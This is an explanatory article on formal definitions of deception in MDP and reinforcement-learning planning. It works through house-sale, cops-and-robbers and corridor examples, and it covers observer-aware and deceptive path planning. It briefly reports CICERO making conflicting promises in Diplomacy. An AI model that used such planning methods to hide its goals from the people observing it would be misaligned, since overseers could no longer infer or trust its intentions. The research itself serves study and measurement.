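# Formal definitions of deception for planning and reinforcement learning agents

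## Markov decision processes and the ordinary meaning of deception

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning study agents that choose actions step by step to collect reward. When such an agent shares an environment with others, their beliefs can change how much reward it collects. A seller earns more if the buyer thinks well of the house, and bank robbers do better if the police guard the wrong bank. Several research groups have therefore tried to define deception mathematically, so that a program can compute it and then reward, penalise or forbid it. Their definitions draw on the mathematics of sequential decisions and on philosophers' long argument about what the word means.

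### States, actions and beliefs

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R), where S is a set of world states and A is a set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

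A policy, π, gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent randomises. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rewards count for more. The Q-function breaks this total down by action. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

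Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onward. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Because later rewards count, an action with a low immediate reward can still be the best one, which is why a robber might take a longer route to the bank.

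An agent in an MDP always knows the current state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set Ω of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The agent now acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over the states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

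The sum over the states the agent may have started from gives the probability that the action led to a given state. The factor O weights this probability by how well that state fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the robot stays put if a wall blocks it. The robot initially considers the three ordinary cells equally likely, then steps east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.1 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After another step east, again without seeing the goal, its belief for the fourth cell rises to 0.736, so it is fairly sure where it is even though it has seen only identical cells.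 The belief contains everything in the robot's history that could help it choose an action, so a planner can treat the belief as the state.

### The house sale

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a seller, Sam, who describes a house to a buyer, Luca. Luca must decide whether to sign up for a showing. Sam is the speaker, whose conduct may deceive, and Luca is the listener, who updates a belief and then acts. A version with made-up numbers is small enough to work through by hand.

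The seller knows whether the house is good or bad, but the buyer starts with only a prior probability of 0.3 that it is good. The buyer's reward for visiting is 10 if the house is good and −5 if it is bad, and the reward for staying home is 0. The seller wants the buyer to visit either way, and can say that the house is good, say that it is bad, or stay silent.

If the buyer believes the house is good with probability b, a visit is worth 10b − 5(1 − b) = 15b − 5, which is positive only when b is above one third. At the prior of 0.3, a visit is worth −0.5, so the buyer narrowly prefers to stay home.

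How far a statement moves the buyer depends on what the buyer assumes about the seller. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, model a naive listener, who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε. Setting ε to 0.05 gives a buyer who trusts statements at 0.95. The house does not change while the two talk, so the update reduces to weighing each possibility by how well it predicts the statement. On hearing "good", the buyer's belief becomes

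0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

| Seller's message | Buyer's belief that the house is good | Value of a visit on that belief | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.30 | −0.50 | Stays home |
| "The house is good" | 0.89 | 8.36 | Visits |
| "The house is bad" | 0.02 | −4.67 | Stays home |

Silence does not change this buyer's prior because the buyer infers nothing from it. A more suspicious buyer would wonder why a seller with a good house had kept quiet.

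These figures are the same whether the house is good or bad, because the buyer sees only the message. If the house is bad and the seller calls it good, the buyer expects 8.36 and gets −5. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) locates the harm of deception in this gap, because false beliefs lead the victim to compute wrong Q-values, so an action that looks profitable actually serves the deceiver. One of the main differences among the formal definitions is whether they measure deception by the buyer's lost reward or by the error in the buyer's belief.

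### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The buyer is unsure about a house, but in other settings an observer is unsure about the agent itself and watches its behaviour to infer its goal. Finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function.

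To infer an agent's reward function from its actions, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Observers are usually assumed to believe that the agent mostly picks actions with high Q-values under its own reward function but sometimes makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then applies as before, with candidate reward functions in place of states. The probability of a reward function R after watching some actions is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with reward R would have acted that way.

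*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) describes police who know that robbers are heading for one of three banks. If the robbers drive straight to their target, their route makes sense for only one bank, and the police can identify it early. If they first drive towards another bank, that bank fits their route better for a while. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), the observer likewise tries to identify a system's goal states, which are those with the highest reward.

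An observer can rarely determine an agent's goal completely from its behaviour, because many reward functions can explain the same actions. A reward of zero everywhere explains any actions, since it makes every policy optimal. An observer who fails to find an agent's goal may have had too little evidence, so the failure alone does not show that the agent was hiding anything.

### What philosophers mean by deceiving

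The dictionary definition of deceiving is "to cause to believe what is false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains why most philosophers find this too broad. Under this definition, a white object in red light would deceive anyone who took it for red. Steffi would also deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and this led him to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis.

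The philosopher Thomas Carson's narrower version is the one that Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, chose to formalise. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not oneself hold to be true. It has four parts:

- **Causation.** The deceiver brings the belief about. Some philosophers add that it must come about through evidence: giving someone an electric shock that makes them believe in vampires is not deceiving them. A Bayesian listener has this condition built in, since only observations move its belief.
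- **Falsity.** The belief is in fact false. If the seller thinks the house is bad, calls it good and turns out to be wrong about it, the buyer ends up with a true belief and the attempt has failed.
- **Disbelief.** The deceiver does not believe the claim. The traditional definition asks for more, namely that the deceiver believes it to be false. The difference matters for someone like Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is in fact dangerous. Carson's wording makes Michael a deceiver and the traditional one does not.
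- **Intention.** The deceiver acts in order to produce the belief. This is what clears Steffi.

On the most widely accepted definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. Unlike deception, lying requires words or some other conventional sign. A seller can deceive a buyer just by painting over damp. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deception has to succeed. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. By chance the comrade is there, so Ibbieta has lied without deceiving them about where the man is.

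Philosophers still argue about several kinds of case, and each of them causes trouble for a formal definition.

Omission is the hardest case. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to let someone go on believing something false, and even to keep someone from learning something true, for example by hiding part of a newspaper so that they never read about an earthquake. Their critics answer that ignorance is different from error. In the house sale, if the seller says nothing about a bad house, the buyer's probability stays at 0.3, so it seems odd to call the buyer deceived.

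People disagree less about true but misleading statements. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without lying, at least on the traditional view. A method that counts only false statements would miss this deception.

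A husband who praises an ugly dress out of kindness meets all four of Carson's conditions if his wife believes him, because none of them requires harm. A definition that measures the listener's losses may well not count this white lie as deception. Abdulhai and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that a loss-based measure can still capture white lies if one chooses the listener's reward function carefully, which makes the measure depend heavily on that choice.

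Most philosophers use "deceive" only for deliberate acts, and say that a person who passes on an honest mistake has misled someone rather than deceived them. A minority, including Chisholm and Feehan, allows that deception can be unintentional.

The 2024 paper also gives reasons for not defining deception as false speech. Every speaker has to omit something, and a false statement can improve a listener's beliefs. For example, if the buyer guesses that a house has 1,200 square feet and the seller rounds 1,950 up to 2,000, the buyer ends up much closer to the truth.

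### Definitions without intention

Intention is hard to establish in a person and harder in a program, so much of the AI literature leaves it out. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that computer science had to widen the psychologists' definition to fit machines that have no beliefs as such, and to allow for deception that benefits the one deceived. Ward and colleagues, however, keep intention and define it by what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

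Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. One of their cases is CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. Their definition allows us to call this deceptive without first deciding whether CICERO has a mind.

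Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, propose three conditions for a deceptive signal. The receiver's resulting action must actually or potentially benefit the signaller, it must be a rational response to the receiver's belief, and that belief must differ from the signaller's own. Unlike the philosophers' definitions, the last condition does not require the belief to be false. Ibbieta, whose captors believed him and released him, would therefore count as a deceiver here but not on Carson's definition. The survey refers elsewhere to inducing false beliefs, so Chen and colleagues may not have intended this result.

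A definition of deception that leaves out intention needs another way to separate deception from error. Chen and colleagues look for signals that become more likely as they become more useful to the signaller, that recur in similar situations, and that demonstrably change what the receiver believes and does. A language model that invents a citation because it lacks the real one does not meet this test for deception, even if the user happens to be pleased. The test needs repeated observations, so it can identify a habit of deceiving but is poorly suited to a single well-placed falsehood, which philosophers would also recognise as deception.

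Benchmarks for AI agents apply similar ideas to individual cases. *Trilemma* (2026) counts systematic attempts to cause a false belief, including through true statements that offer another reason in place of the real one. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares what an agent tells the user with the record of what it did. Silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. Honest uncertainty does not count, and neither does relying on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to doubt. The benchmark makes no claim about intent, but the agent's knowledge still matters, much as it does in Carson's disbelief condition.

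### Why an MDP alone is not enough

All these definitions refer to what somebody else believes, but an MDP doesn't represent another agent's beliefs. It contains one agent and a world, and the reward R(s, a) depends only on the state and the agent's action. Suppose one wrote the seller's problem as an MDP with the states "good house" and "bad house" and the three messages as actions. The reward function would have to give each message a fixed value, perhaps 1 for "the house is good" and 0 for the others. The best policy would then be to say "the house is good" every time, and it would earn the same reward if the buyer had already decided or was absent.

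One could make the model more realistic by including the buyer's behaviour in the transition function, so that a visit is more likely after praise than after silence. A learning agent would soon learn that praise increases its reward, and a person watching would probably call its behaviour deceptive. But no variable in the model represents what the buyer believes, so the model cannot represent a false belief. Using a POMDP does not by itself solve this problem, because the belief in a POMDP is that of the agent making the decisions, here the seller, who already knows the state of the house.

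Ornik and Topcu call the agent's problem "nominal" when it has no adversary. Their definition of deception begins by letting the reward function depend on the adversary's belief as well as on the agent's state and action.

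## Another agent's belief as part of the state

In Ornik and Topcu's nominal problem, the agent has a reward R(s, a), and its nominal policy maximises the expected total of R. For bank robbers in a town without police, that means taking the shortest road to the target and staying there. An adversary changes the problem only through its belief about the agent.

### Belief-induced reward

The belief space ℬ is the set of beliefs the observer might hold. Depending on the problem, a belief can concern any property of the agent that matters to the observer, such as the agent's goal, next action or position. A belief need not be a probability distribution. In the robbers example, the police always settle on one bank, so with three banks ℬ has three elements.

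The belief-induced reward L(s, B, a) replaces R and is what the agent receives for taking action a in state s while the observer believes B. L and R will usually be related, for instance by L(s, B, a) = R(s, a) + H(B), where H depends only on the belief, but the theory does not require this. For the robbers, L is positive at the target bank if the police believe the target is another bank, negative if they believe it is the right one, and zero everywhere else.

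The same method fixes the MDP for the house sale. The seller's reward is 1 if the buyer's belief that the house is good ends up above one third, and 0 otherwise. Praise now increases the seller's reward only when it raises the buyer's belief above one third, so the seller gains nothing by praising the house to a buyer who is absent or already convinced.

The model also needs an update rule, f, which gives the probability of each possible next belief. In general, f can depend on everything the agent has done so far, but Ornik and Topcu restrict it to a memoryless rule f(s, B, a, B′), in which the next belief B′ depends only on the current state s, the current belief B and the action a. Many learning methods fit this restriction, including online inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts an estimate of the agent's reward function slightly after each observed action.

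### Why this is an ordinary MDP

With a memoryless update, the agent's state and the observer's belief can be treated as a single, larger state (s, B). If the agent takes action a, the probability of moving to the pair (s′, B′) is

T(s, a, s′) × f(s, B, a, B′)

This depends only on the current pair and the action, and so does the reward L(s, B, a). The pairs therefore form an MDP, and any method that solves MDPs will find the best deceptive policy. Value iteration, the standard one, computes the best total that the agent can expect with k + 1 steps left from the best total with k steps left:

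V₍ₖ₊₁₎(s, B) = max over a of [ L(s, B, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) f(s, B, a, B′) Vₖ(s′, B′) ]

The sum runs over all next pairs, and V₀ is zero. An action can now be worth taking solely for its effect on B′, even if it earns no reward itself and moves the agent away from its goal.

The optimal policy depends only on the current pair of world state and observer belief, because nothing else in the past affects later rewards or transitions. If there is a deadline, the policy also depends on the number of steps left. If the observer grew harder to fool after each trick, the pair would no longer be enough, since two runs could reach the same pair after different numbers of tricks. Adding a count of past tricks to the observer's belief would fix this but make the state space larger.

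The main practical limit is the number of state-belief pairs. In a finite model this is the number of states times the number of beliefs, but an observer who holds probabilities has infinitely many possible beliefs. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) applies the same reduction to such an observer, who may also see only part of what the agent does. Each pair still has finitely many successors, so a planner can search forward from the starting pair. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) instead uses value iteration on a regular grid of beliefs.

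Neither approach removes the underlying difficulty. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) proves that with a Bayesian observer and a fixed horizon, deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and researchers do not expect a fast general method. The proof uses cases where the observer's belief records every earlier choice, so the number of beliefs to consider can double at each step.

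Later papers use a more specific version called a deceptive MDP. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) defines it as the tuple (S, A, T, ℛ, r, ℬ, L, γ). Here r is the agent's real reward function, and ℛ is a set of candidate reward functions that contains r and at least one fake. The observer has a belief about which candidate is real. The agent maximises the discounted sum of L.

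Lewis and Miller credit this definition to Ornik and Topcu, but it is narrower than the original, which has no set of candidates. Ornik and Topcu's second example does not fit the narrower definition. In that example, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, and the observer knows its goal and reward function but may not know where it is. The agent earns more the closer it is to the goal, but nothing while the observer's estimate of its position is within one cell of the truth. It can use camouflage, which hides a move with probability 0.9 but reduces its reward by 5 per step. The belief space is the set of 25 cells, so there are 625 pairs of actual and estimated position. Under the optimal policy, the agent approaches in camouflage and stays hidden at the goal until the observer spots it. It then walks away in plain view so that the observer follows, and returns in camouflage.

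### Cops and robbers

The main example is also a grid world. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Its moves always succeed, and the police see every move. One of three candidate cells is the true goal, and the nominal reward is 10 for every step the agent spends there.

At each step, the police keep their current belief with probability 1 − p. The remaining probability p is split equally among the candidate banks that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing on. If there are none, the belief doesn't change. Suppose p is 0.1 and the police believe the first bank is the target. If the robbers move closer to only the second and third banks, the police still believe it is the first with probability 0.9, and switch to each of the other two with probability 0.05. If the robbers move closer to only the first and second banks, the police still believe it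 is the first with probability 0.95, and switch to the second with probability 0.05.

The belief-induced reward at the true goal is +10 per step while the police believe the goal is another bank and −10 per step while they believe it is the right one. The reward is zero elsewhere.

Robbers who follow the nominal policy drive straight to the bank and stay. Every step there gives the police another chance to learn the truth, and once they know it, nothing changes their minds. The average reward per step therefore tends to −10, the lowest possible. Ornik and Topcu computed the optimal policy for p = 0.1 and simulated it 100 times over 2,000 steps. Its average reward approached about 3.9 per step. In a typical run, the robbers reach the bank after eight steps and stay until the police realize it is the target. They take one reward of −10, leave, and head for another candidate until the police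 believe that one is the target, then return to the bank.

Further simulations restricted where the robbers could go. Forbidding one of the two false goals made almost no difference, because the robbers used the other as the decoy. Forbidding both lowered their rewards considerably, since they could approach a false goal but never stand on it.

The figure of 3.9 depends on the police falling for the same trick repeatedly over 2,000 steps. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that such an observer is easy to fool, and a later section covers observers who learn from repetition.

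### A corridor solved by hand

A corridor of three cells, with a decoy at the left end and the bank at the right, is small enough to solve completely. A single robber starts in the middle and can step left, step right or wait. The observer believes the robber's target is one end or the other, and follows the same update rule with p = 0.2. Entering the bank ends the run, with a reward of +10 if the observer is wrong at that point and −10 if the observer is right. If the robber runs out of moves, the reward is 0.

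Backward induction solves the last move first and then works back from the deadline.

With one move left, only a robber in the middle can reach the bank. If the observer is wrong, stepping into the bank reveals the truth with probability 0.2, so the step is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If the observer is already right, the step is worth −10, so waiting, which is worth 0, is better. At the decoy, the robber's value is 0 whether the observer is right or wrong.

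With two moves left, the values at the middle cell are still 6 and 0, because a robber who retreats to the decoy has no time to reach the bank. If the robber is at the decoy and the observer is wrong, the robber can now walk to the middle. That is a step towards the bank, so the observer stays wrong with probability 0.8, and the value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. If the observer is right, the value at the decoy is still 0.

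Active deception becomes worthwhile at the third move from the end. If the robber is in the middle and the observer's belief is correct, stepping to the decoy fools the observer with probability 0.2, so the move is worth 0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.96. Waiting at the decoy has the same effect on the observer and is also worth 0.96. If the observer's belief is wrong, the decoy cell is still worth 4.8.

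With four moves left, the robber has two chances to fool an observer whose belief is correct. Stepping from the middle to the decoy is worth 0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 1.728, and so is waiting at the decoy. If the robber is at the decoy and the observer's belief is wrong, walking to the middle is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 4.992. The second term, 0.192, comes from the chance to retreat and try again if the observer corrects its belief.

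| Moves left | Middle, observer wrong | Middle, observer right | Decoy, observer wrong | Decoy, observer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (enter bank) | 0 (wait) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 (enter bank) | 0 (wait) | 4.8 (go to middle) | 0 |
| 3 | 6 (enter bank) | 0.96 (go to decoy) | 4.8 (go to middle) | 0.96 (wait) |
| 4 | 6 (enter bank) | 1.728 (go to decoy) | 4.992 (go to middle) | 1.728 (wait) |

The best action in the middle depends on what the observer believes, so a policy based on position alone could not represent it. If the observer's initial belief is correct and there are four moves, a robber who ignores the observer gets −10 and the optimal robber expects 1.728. Staying out of the bank would raise the result from −10 to 0 without misleading anyone, and the trip to the decoy adds only the remaining 1.728. The optimal robber enters the bank in only 28.8% of runs.

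The same correction applies to the grid world. Robbers who never went near the bank would have scored 0, so the optimal average of 3.9 per step is a gain of 3.9 over staying away, compared with almost 14 over the nominal average of −10.

### What the agent may not know

So far the agent has known the observer's current belief, the update rule and the effect of beliefs on reward. An adversary has good reason to hide all of these. Ornik and Topcu consider what happens when each is unknown to the agent, and in every case they arrive at a type of problem that others had already studied.

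#### Unknown beliefs

If the agent cannot see what the observer believes, it knows s but not B in the pair (s, B). Ong, Png and colleagues (2009), in *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, call this a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP in which some components of the state are fully visible. The agent needs a probability distribution over the hidden components only. Their example is an underwater vehicle that knows its depth and heading exactly but is unsure of its horizontal position. It needs a distribution over 100 positions rather than all 12,000 states.

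For the robbers, the hidden component is the belief of the police. They start with a probability for each possible belief and update it with f after every move:

Pr₍ₜ₊₁₎(B′) = Σ Prₜ(B) f(s, B, a, B′)

They then choose actions by the average of L under these probabilities.

In the corridor, this uncertainty greatly lowers the robber's expected reward. Suppose that the robber has four moves and thinks the observer equally likely to be right or wrong. Entering the bank at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. The robber could instead step to the decoy, which raises the chance that the observer is wrong from 0.5 to 0.6, and wait there once, which raises it to 0.68. Walking back to the middle lowers it to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544. Entering the bank then has an expected reward of 0.544 × 6 + 0.456 × (−10) ≈ −1.30, so the robber does best to stay away and get 0. A robber who could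 see the observer's belief would expect 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1.728 = 3.864. With six moves, a robber who can't see the belief could wait at the decoy twice more and expect about 0.18, slightly better than staying away.

In the grid world, Ornik and Topcu used an approximate policy for this case, because exact solutions are hard to compute. This policy did worse than the one with full knowledge but much better than the nominal one. A robber who has just received −10 at the bank can conclude that the police know the target, but the simulation did not allow that inference.

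#### Unknown belief dynamics

If the agent instead knows what the observer believes now but not how the observer learns, the problem becomes a robust MDP. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a robust MDP as an MDP with a set of possible transition functions rather than a single one, in which the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case return over that set.

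The answer depends on how freely the unknown rule can vary. Suppose the corridor robber knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.3. The observer's belief is correct at the start, and there are four moves. If p has one fixed value, the worst case is 0.1, and visiting the decoy is worth 1.368. If p can differ from state to state and from step to step, the worst case is an observer who learns slowly when the robber is at the decoy and quickly when the robber heads for the bank. The value then falls to 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.532, where 2.8 is the value of being at the decoy when the observer is wrong, and 0.28 is the value of still being there when the observer is right.

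Ornik and Topcu allow the rule to change over time, partly because this version is usually easier to compute. It also covers some observers who remember the past, provided that their behaviour at each step stays within the set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that step-by-step methods such as value iteration work in general only if the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. Choosing the worst case separately can make the agent too pessimistic, as it did for the corridor robber, because few real observers learn slowly or quickly depending on which hurts the agent more.

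#### Unknown effect on reward

The agent may also be unsure how the observer will act on a belief, and therefore how much that belief is worth. If the reward L can take a range of values and may change at every step, the agent can use the lowest value for each state, belief and action, which leaves an ordinary MDP with this worst-case reward. The problem is generally much harder to solve if L is fixed but unknown. In practice, agents probably often don't know L. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that L is unobservable in practice and typically has to be designed by hand.

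Ornik and Topcu tested both kinds of worst-case policy in the grid world. In one test the robbers knew only that p was between 0.05 and 0.2, and in the other they knew only that the reward for a successful step at the bank was between 1 and 20. The true values were 0.1 and 10. Both policies averaged about 3.5, compared with 3.9 for full knowledge. The loss was small because the robbers' best behaviour changes little with the exact numbers. This is not true of every problem. If the corridor robber has to assume a reward of 1 instead of 10, entering the bank is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 even when the observer is wrong, so the robber never enters.

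Assuming one definite rule is also risky. When the robbers planned for p = 0.1, they lost little if the true value was close to that, but their rewards could fall substantially if the difference exceeded 0.1.

### Does the definition pick out deception?

Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of information about L, or about the dynamics of the observer's belief, to design a better policy. This definition is very broad because it does not require the observer to end up with a false belief or the agent to gain from one.

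Suppose a courier replaces the robber in the corridor and has three moves left. A customer is waiting at one of two doors, and the courier earns 10 for arriving at the right-hand door if the customer expects the delivery there, and loses 10 otherwise. The customer starts out expecting it on the left and learns by the same rule with p = 0.2. Going straight to the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. The courier does better to step left and then return to the middle, because the return is a step to the right and gives the customer an extra chance to learn. If the customer then expects the delivery on the right, the courier goes there and earns 10. Otherwise it stays away and earns nothing, so the plan has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

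The courier plans a better route by using knowledge of what the customer believes and how the customer learns, which meets Ornik and Topcu's definition of deception. But the courier benefits only if the customer learns the truth. The courier's first step is the same one the robber takes to mislead the police.

Robotics researchers call behaviour legible if it makes the agent's goal clear. Lepers and colleagues tested a legible agent in a maze where the observer could see only one row of cells. On its way to the left-hand goal, the agent went to the leftmost visible cell and returned there several times before moving on, because each appearance made the observer more confident that it was heading for that goal.

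A natural reply is that L, rather than the rest of the formalism, determines whether the agent is deceptive. Miura and Zilberstein make this explicit with their observer-aware MDP, which is essentially the same construction, with a reward that depends on the observer's assumed belief. They present it as a general tool for planning under observation. Rewarding belief in the true goal makes the agent legible, and rewarding belief in a false goal makes it deceptive. In one of their examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient first move for ARMS is to unstack the S, but this would also suit RAMS. The most legible agent begins by putting the R on top of the A, which is less efficient but shows which word it intends to spell.

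This reply defends the mathematics convincingly, since a planner needs the same calculation whether it wants to inform or mislead. It defends the definition less well, because it concedes that something about L must be added before the word "deception" applies. An obvious addition would be that the agent earns more when the observer's belief is false than when it is true. Both of Ornik and Topcu's examples meet this condition, but the courier does not. How to score a belief is a separate choice, and the next section compares several ways of measuring how well an agent hides its goal.

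Even that condition would leave some awkward cases. A robber who goes home after seeing that the police know the target has used knowledge of their belief but has deceived nobody. Another robber finds the police already watching the wrong bank and goes straight to the right one. This robber profits from a false belief but didn't cause it, as Carson's definition requires. Ornik and Topcu's discussion of the robbers example seems to exclude the second case, since they describe a deceptive agent as one that does not "merely" take the most direct path. Yet the optimal deceptive policy, computed from the observer's beliefs, selects the direct path here. The word "deceptive" would describe particular actions that change the observer's belief for the worse more accurately than it describes the whole policy.

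The test in the 2025 survey *AI Deception* also depends on what the receiver does in response, whereas the observer in Ornik and Topcu's model takes no action.

### An observer who never acts

In cops and robbers, only the robbers make choices. The police do not move around the grid or decide when to make an arrest. Their belief changes by a fixed rule, and the −10 represents whatever they would do based on that belief. This is therefore a control problem rather than a game, so an ordinary optimal policy exists and the planner does not need to find an equilibrium between two strategies that respond to each other.

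In an interactive POMDP, each agent holds beliefs about the other agents as well as about the world. Miura and Zilberstein show that this general model reduces to their observer-aware MDP under five assumptions: the observer's only action is to do nothing, the agent knows how the observer interprets behaviour, the observer sees every state and action, the agent sees every state, and rewards depend on the observer only through its belief. The reduced problem is still hard, though much less so than the general one.

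Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* that assuming a passive observer severely limits deceptive path planning, because a real adversary may block the route while the agent is still travelling. The assumption is reasonable when the observer responds late or its response has a predictable effect. In their model, the observer can remove parts of the road network or raise the cost of travelling along them, and it chooses the intervention it expects to hurt the agent most, given its current belief about the agent's goal. The agent therefore tries to follow paths that give the observer little useful information for this choice. In grid-world tests, it found lower-cost routes than agents that assumed a passive observer and agents that planned for the worst case, provided that the intervention came while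 deception could still influence it.

*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) models both sides as players in a zero-sum stochastic game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An observer that makes its own choices cannot be represented by only a fixed update rule and a number inside L.

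## Measuring how well an agent hides its goal

Ornik and Topcu do not specify how much each of the observer's beliefs should be worth to the agent. If the belief is about the agent's goal, one can score it by how strongly the observer favours a wrong goal or by how unsure the observer is. The first score measures "simulation" (showing the false) and the second "dissimulation" (hiding the true), terms that planning researchers took from the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. Both scores require a model of how an observer infers the probability of each goal from the agent's movements. Other definitions measure how closely an agent's observed behaviour resembles prescribed behaviour.

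### Recognising a goal from travel costs

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines deception for an agent that crosses a map to reach a goal. In its example, a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five destinations, and an observer plans to send an assassin to the right one. The observer knows the map, the starting point and the candidate goals, and at first considers every goal equally likely.

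This observer assumes that travellers take cheap routes, and judges each goal by how much closer the agent has come to it:

cost difference = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

Here, s is the start, n is the agent's current location, g is a candidate goal, and optc is the cost of the lowest-cost route between two points. A goal is more probable when its cost difference is lower.

The formula uses only the agent's current location, not the route that led there. A planner can therefore work out the observer's probabilities for every point on the map before the agent sets off. But such an observer has no memory, so if the convoy drives up to a hotel and passes it without stopping, the observer will for some distance still rate that hotel the most likely destination. As Masters and Sardina point out, a human would realise immediately that the hotel was not the goal.

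A step is truthful if it takes the agent to a point where the real goal is more probable than every other goal. All other steps are deceptive and involve dissimulation, which occurs whenever a false goal is at least as probable as the real one. A deceptive step also involves simulation if a false goal is more probable than the real one. The size of the simulation is the difference between the two probabilities.

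### The last deceptive point

An observer who sees everything eventually sees the agent stop at its goal, so no path can hide the goal to the end. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where the real goal does not have the highest probability, and after it a rational observer identifies the goal correctly.

Masters and Sardina define the *extent* of a deception as path completion at the last deceptive point. Path completion, optc(s, g) − optc(n, g), is how much of the necessary journey the agent has finished. It measures how late the point comes better than a count of steps, which an agent could increase indefinitely by driving in circles. Masters and Sardina also define a path's *density* as 1 divided by its number of truthful steps.

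Suppose bank robbers drive through a city with a square street grid, where each block has a path cost of 1. Their target is three blocks east and four blocks north of the start. One decoy bank is three blocks west and four north of the start, and another is eight blocks north. Three routes compare as follows.

| Route | Length | Extent | Truthful steps | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks east, then four north | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1/7 |
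| Four blocks north, then three east | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| To the western decoy, then to the target | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 |

Driving east first reveals the target at once, because only that bank gets closer. Driving north first brings all three banks closer at the same rate, so the police learn nothing about the target for four blocks. This adds no distance, since both direct routes have the same length. The trip to the western decoy keeps the police from identifying the target for ten blocks instead of four, but they still know the destination for the last three blocks.

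No route on this map could do better than an extent of 4. Around the real goal there is a zone in which it is always the most probable goal, and Masters and Sardina derive a lower bound on its radius. On the cheapest route from the real goal to a decoy, they look for the point where both goals have the same cost difference. Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cost between the two goals. If the point lies at distance β from the real goal, it lies at distance c − β from the decoy, so β − a = (c − β) − b, which gives

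β = (a + c − b) / 2

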